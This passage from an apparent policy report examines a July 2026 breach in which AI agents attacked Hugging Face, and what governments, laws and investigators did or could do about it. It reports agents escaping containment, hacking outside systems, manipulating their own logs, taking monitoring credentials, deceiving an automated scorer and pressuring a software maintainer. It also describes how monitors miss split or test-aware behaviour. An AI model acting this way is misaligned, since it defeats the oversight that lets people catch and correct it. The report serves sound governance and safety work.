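Trump's statements leave it unclear how firmly the government supports the Accord. He called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press, and signed the Accord two weeks later. In early October he announced a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, which had adopted a charter by mid-month, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). In November he told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails that kept America close to China, then told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. His tone changed more than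 his policy, which throughout the autumn was to accept company controls and resist rules that might slow American developers.

### The United States, China and other governments

In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a similar direct line eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's networks, officials could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack, though the channel would not make such a break-in less likely.

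Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

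These meetings matter because the usual objection to slowing down is that China would not do the same. That objection still stands, because neither government has yet said what it would give up or how the other could check. The reports also do not connect either meeting to the breach. Either the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship or rivalry over a powerful technology would have been reason enough to talk.

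Responses elsewhere are harder to attribute to the July breach. The European Union's AI Act long predates it. In Britain, government testers found a further incident involving an Anthropic model, according to the company's September assessment. Such testing makes a warning more likely to be noticed, but it does not by itself limit what causes incidents.

### Fast movement or mostly promises

People who see these months as encouraging can point to how much changed and how quickly. No major laboratory adopted the pause that outsiders proposed in 2023, but in 2026 the leaders of two of the most advanced laboratories asked for the means to slow down, and one of them held back a model. Axios concluded that the industry had never had such a reckoning in a decade of safety warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely, largely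 because of the letter.

The doubters have the stronger case on results. Nearly every step was voluntary, and companies kept releasing better models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on a combined index of many benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Epoch judged that the new score beat the earlier trend. Because training takes time, the effects of the summer's pause might still appear in later models, but no slowdown was visible by December.

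Money also makes restraint difficult. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Fear of China then gives companies and politicians a respectable reason not to slow down. That fear is a reasonable argument against one country stopping alone, but the letter's signers accept this, which is why they asked for an international effort. The argument goes too far when used against their request, because it would rule out even finding out whether China would agree.

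Before the breach, officials compelled companies to hold back particular models because of their capabilities. Afterwards, the main public measure was a set of promises. Federal policy did not necessarily become weaker, since the secret review framework may be stricter than it looks. But an alarming capability seems to have led officials to use compulsion at least as much as an actual loss of control did.

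Effective coordination, in the sense used to define q, requires limits that rivals observe and that someone can check. The breach had not produced such limits by early December. This is only weak evidence for a low q, because successful responses usually take longer than five months. Suppose someone thinks q is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.2, and that a response that will eventually succeed has a 20% chance of being complete within five months. The probability of seeing no complete response by then is 0.88 if q is 0.6 and 0.96 if q is 0.2, so the probability they assign to q being 0.6 falls only from 50% to 48%.

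The slow pace is a problem because, if Hobbhahn is right about automated researchers, a response that succeeds only in 2030 may come too late. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators of the breach similarly called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

### What a comparison with no breach would require

Judging how much the breach contributed requires estimating what companies and governments would have done without it. Anthropic had already called for a way to pause, officials were already restricting models, and OpenAI had its own reasons to worry about Astra.

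The best evidence of the breach's effect would be forecasts made before 21 July. If informed forecasters had given a 30% chance that the leading companies would accept outside audits by the end of the year, and a 50% chance a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the breach would have raised their estimate by roughly 20 percentage points, minus the effect of any other news that week. Forecasts made now would be much less useful, because people who know what happened tend to think it was always likely.

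Dated documents could also help. Early drafts of the letter would show whether the organizers began before the disclosure and whether they changed the text because of it. Drafts of the Accord might show when the passage about hacking appeared. OpenAI's training schedule from June would show how much training the pause delayed. The FTC's first internal memo would show what prompted its inquiry.

Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, so the alarm over what it found was partly an effect of the breach. It is less clear whether the breach led to Coxon's resignation and Amodei's warning, since both may have come from worries about automated research that people already had in June.

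On the evidence so far, the training pause, Hawley's investigation and the lawsuit would almost certainly not have happened without the breach or another like it. The letter and the delay to Astra probably would have happened anyway. The Accord is the hardest to judge. The administration had been looking for a way to deal with powerful models since April and might have reached some agreement with the companies without the breach, but probably not one in which the companies promised that their models would not hack anyone.

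## Preparing institutions to notice and use a warning

The public learned of the July breach largely because OpenAI's agents attacked another company, which noticed and announced it. If the agents had broken into only OpenAI's own network, outsiders might never have heard about it. Preparation can make the next warning depend less on luck. In the simple model, better detection raises w, plans drafted in advance raise q, and emergency measures that still work when taken late raise L.

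Modest improvements in w, q and L together can matter more than a larger improvement in any one of them. Suppose w is 0.6, q is 0.3 and L is 0.20, with E at 0.40 and C at 0.70 as before. Waiting is then worth 0.29. Its value rises to 0.32 if w increases to 0.8, to 0.35 if q increases to 0.5, or to 0.37 if L increases to 0.30, all still below the 0.40 from acting now. With all three changes, waiting is worth 0.46, which is more than acting now.

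### Catching rare events

Serious misbehaviour can be very rare in a company's records. When Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, it found six in which Claude had got into other organizations' systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. To have a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 39% of all the runs.

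Companies therefore use software to flag suspicious runs. But a monitor that caught 99% of the bad runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would have produced about 1,410 false alarms along with the six real ones. Staff who see that many false alarms can easily dismiss a real one.

AI models can sort the alerts, but they make mistakes too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the logs from the July breach, although agents running on that model had taken part in it. The model often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious. A commenter in the forum discussion of that investigation worried that future agents might split an attack among themselves so that no single log looked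 suspicious.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, prefers strict limits on access and live monitoring of the network, which companies already use against dishonest employees. These methods work even if a model's written reasoning is misleading. Companies can monitor both the network and the model's written reasoning, and probably should.

Employees can report what monitors miss or managers ignore. In a letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), a senator quoted the anonymous OpenAI employee who had described earlier incidents, and demanded a list of every case in which the company's agents had escaped containment. Without the employee, the senator might not have known to ask. California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees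 whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer with other duties who noticed a problem might have to rely on other laws.

### What the reporting laws would reveal

California and New York have each passed a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents".

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
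| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the report contains | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model | The same four items, according to IRMI |

In California, a developer has to alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

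*California SB 53* (2025) covers four kinds of incident. In the first, someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and people die or are injured. In the second, a catastrophic risk materializes, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. In the third, a loss of control kills or injures someone. In the fourth, which does not require any victims, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

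The July breach hurt nobody physically and did limited damage, so it could qualify only as the fourth kind. Even that is debatable, because the agents tried to disguise their cheating mainly from an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York adopted several of California's key definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so its law probably leaves a similar gap. Much of the industry called the breach a warning, but it might not have been reportable under either law.

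Short deadlines also don't help with incidents that nobody has noticed. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, but the company found it only in its July search.

The public may not see the reports either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that they are exempt from the state's public records law, although California may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other agencies. From 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual summary, but its figures will be anonymous and combined. The California Legislature also provided for developers to send confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. These reports could help an agency that can act on its own authority, but they would do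 little for a coalition that needs a visible event to win people over.

Firms with the best evidence have strong reasons to keep it to themselves, since disclosure can bring subpoenas, lawsuits and new restrictions. A legal duty to report helps, but a company can still choose not to look very hard for problems. Aviation deals with part of this problem by letting pilots and others report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties. AI developers could get similar protection for near misses they report promptly, and face much heavier penalties for those they conceal. Protection that is too generous would excuse carelessness, so it should probably not extend to harm to outsiders.

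### A scale for loss of control

Individual reports are more useful if officials can tell whether the situation is getting worse. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven "indicators", kinds of behaviour that could precede a loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal the developers did not intend, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. An "indication" is documented evidence that one of these has occurred, and the indications determine a warning level.

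| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm |
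| 5 | Controls fail, corrections do not work, and harm is large |

On 6 August the institute rated that summer's incidents at Level 2. The one it found most worrying came from tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

That rating is debatable. The institute found three indicators in the British case (deception, manipulation and unauthorized acquisition of resources), and its February table puts any single case with three or more at Level 4. But one of the framework's authors told the Institute for Security and Technology in an interview that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 is the point where people may no longer be able to reverse the situation. By that test the case belongs much lower, because one person's refusal stopped it. The institute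 also assessed the case before the August reports described how the July agents had tried to falsify their records.

Little depended on the rating because no government had tied any action to it. If Level 4 automatically stopped a company's training, lawyers would argue over this kind of ambiguity. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors also acknowledge that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use and may act faster than people can respond. A government using the scale to prevent a disaster would therefore have to act at Level 2 or 3.

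### Investigating causes and setting the terms

A scale shows how serious an incident was but not why it happened. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents reasoned, and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and check whether the developer's proposed fix addressed it.

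Investigators would need enough access to run the models themselves, recreate the behaviour, read complete logs, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. They might also have a model retrained without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

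The outside inquiry into the July breach was narrow. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions. None covered how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well the safeguards had worked. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

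If the investigation had ended after the two days OpenAI first offered, it would have missed one of the most alarming facts about the breach. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days on its premises. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that they discovered the agents' extensive efforts to manipulate their own logs only on the second-to-last day.

In the forum discussion, one critic praised the investigators' work but said the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite them next time. The critic suggested a law requiring companies to accept an investigation of any incident above a set severity. Kahn also wants a regulator with the power to demand evidence, and cites Peter Wildeford's point that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this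 way. Others replied to the critic that OpenAI had twice given the investigators more data, and that a limited outside report was much better than the company's account alone.

Both sides have a point. The report revealed much that embarrassed OpenAI, but the investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about what to write and redact. They stand by their conclusions. People who depend on a company's goodwill can hardly avoid this worry, whereas a regulator with legal powers would not need an invitation. America's National Transportation Safety Board, for example, lets manufacturers help with technical work on a crash but decides for itself what to examine and publish.

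### The first 72 hours

Evidence also has to reach people who are ready to use it. Kingdon's account calls for a ready proposal, and some people who work on AI governance also want a response planned almost hour by hour. Their plan covers the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month. It specifies who explains the event to the public, who briefs officials, which respected outsiders can vouch for the explanation, and which single measure to ask for. It also includes answers to likely bad ideas and a list of people to call in other countries.

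Speed matters because the first plausible explanation of an incident tends to stick. Reporters may present the incident as one company's mistake or as a sign of a general problem, and people who have accepted one version rarely follow the corrections.

Such a plan would have been difficult to carry out in July. Seventy-two hours after Hugging Face announced the attack, the public still did not know whose agents were responsible, and a confident early story about stolen answers would have been wrong. A better first statement would separate known facts from guesses and ask for a step worth taking whatever the explanation turned out to be. In July, that step could have been an order to preserve every log and admit outside investigators. Kahn reports that OpenAI had not kept about 10% of the agents' logs.

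The choice of spokespeople also matters, because sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study gave little weight to well-known alignment researchers. Security officials or engineers with no stake in the argument might persuade more people. Elected politicians who already know the subject can speak quickly, but they don't always. Three state legislators, including the sponsors of the California and New York laws, called the breach a "warning shot" and asked companies to form a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They did so on 4 September, 45 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

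Moving fast increases the risk of a false alarm. A single false alarm may do little damage to credibility, as the hurricane evidence suggests, but a long series could do much more. People who issue warnings can protect their credibility by saying how sure they are and correcting errors openly. Government AI institutes could also combine worrying test results into one prominent report every six months, instead of publishing a stream that people get used to. That would delay an ordinary finding by about three months on average, so urgent ones would need a separate route.

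### Commitments triggered by an event

A company or government can also decide in advance what it will do if a particular test result or event occurs. People then argue about the response before anyone knows which company will have to stop.

Suppose a regulator and the leading companies agree on a test in which an AI agent gets an ordinary task inside a sealed copy of a company's network. The trigger is met if, in at least 3 of 20 runs, the agent breaks out and starts a copy of itself on a machine it was not allowed to use.

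| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Beforehand | Companies publish the trigger, and the regulator appoints two testing groups. |
| Day 0 | The first group records at least three escapes and tells the company and the regulator at the same moment. |
| Within 24 hours | The company stops training the model and cuts its copies off from the internet. |
| Within 72 hours | The regulator alerts the other companies, which run the test on their own models. |
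| By day 14 | The second group repeats the test. If it finds fewer than three escapes, the pause ends. Otherwise the pause continues until the regulator accepts a fix and the model passes a new test. |

If a model escapes in 30% of such runs on average, the first test has about a 96% chance of setting off the trigger. If it escapes in only 2%, the chance is below 1%. The second test makes a mistaken long pause even less likely, so a false alarm would usually cause a two-week delay.

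These figures are reliable only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognized the test and held back would pass, so the agreement should also include triggers based on real events, such as a break-in at an outside company. Real events are harder to explain away, but they happen later and may harm people.

The testers must be able to verify the result without relying on the company. They need the actual model in its most capable form and enough computing power to run it. Under the terms of the July inquiry, no outsider could have verified a trigger that depended on the main model. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord could perhaps do this work, but only if the standards they check include such a test.

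A company could still change the trigger, and Anthropic has already weakened its promise to pause. A trigger based on a count of escapes leaves less room for dispute than the wording of OpenAI's "critical" threshold did. California requires large developers to publish and explain any major change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, and can fine them up to $1 million for each failure to follow their own framework. These rules make changes public but do not prevent them, and the fine is small next to the cost of halting a major training run. A stricter rule would require the regulator's consent to any change and bar all changes once testing had begun.

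### Keeping late action possible

Even an ideal trigger is of little use if nobody can carry out the response. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control would take extreme effort or sacrifice from those in which it would be impossible. In the first case, responders should prepare to contain the system and neutralize the threat. They need automatic circuit breakers for accidents, because people may react too slowly, and measures that escalate in stages for a system that resists control. In the second case, responding afterwards would be useless, so society has to limit in advance what an AI could reach or damage.

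This distinction matters for L, because preparing for emergencies improves the odds only in the damaging cases. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also recommends comprehensive response plans. In August, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) called for a simpler measure, a kill switch. A kill switch works only if it reaches every copy of the system and the system cannot disable it. The July agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the people and equipment responsible for a shutdown should probably be separate from the network the agents use.

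Cotra expects agents to be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within about six months of August 2026. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and bring newer models into the operation as they appeared. If she is right, there is little time to build an independent shutdown system. Another clear warning also may not come, because more careful agents would leave less evidence and companies could cover up what remained.

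Growing dependence on AI would also make a shutdown more disruptive. If hospitals, banks and armies rely on a system when it fails, officials may prefer a quick patch, and may play down the danger to justify that choice. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* similarly examines how society could drift into a "state of vulnerability". Regulators could require essential services to keep a tested way of working without AI, much as hospitals keep backup generators. They could also stop developers from training the next model while leaving older ones in use, as OpenAI did during its summer pause. Neither measure solves the problem if the dangerous system is already in wide use.

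### Relying on a tragedy

Some people object to planning around warnings at all, because many warnings are disasters with victims. A strategy that depends on a warning gives its supporters a reason to want things to go wrong. At worst, someone might let a preventable accident happen, or even cause one, believing it would save more lives later.

Those who favour preparation reply that firefighters train for fires without wanting any. They also reject any attempt to bring a warning about, and argue that a good strategy should work even if none comes. Most of the measures here meet that standard. Incident reports, independent investigations and backup systems would prevent ordinary harm anyway, and triggers based on test results can prompt action before anyone is hurt. But the 72-hour plan is useful only if something goes wrong. Those who draw it up can meet part of the objection by putting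 as much effort into near misses as they would into a disaster, and by publishing every fault they find as soon as it is safe to do so.
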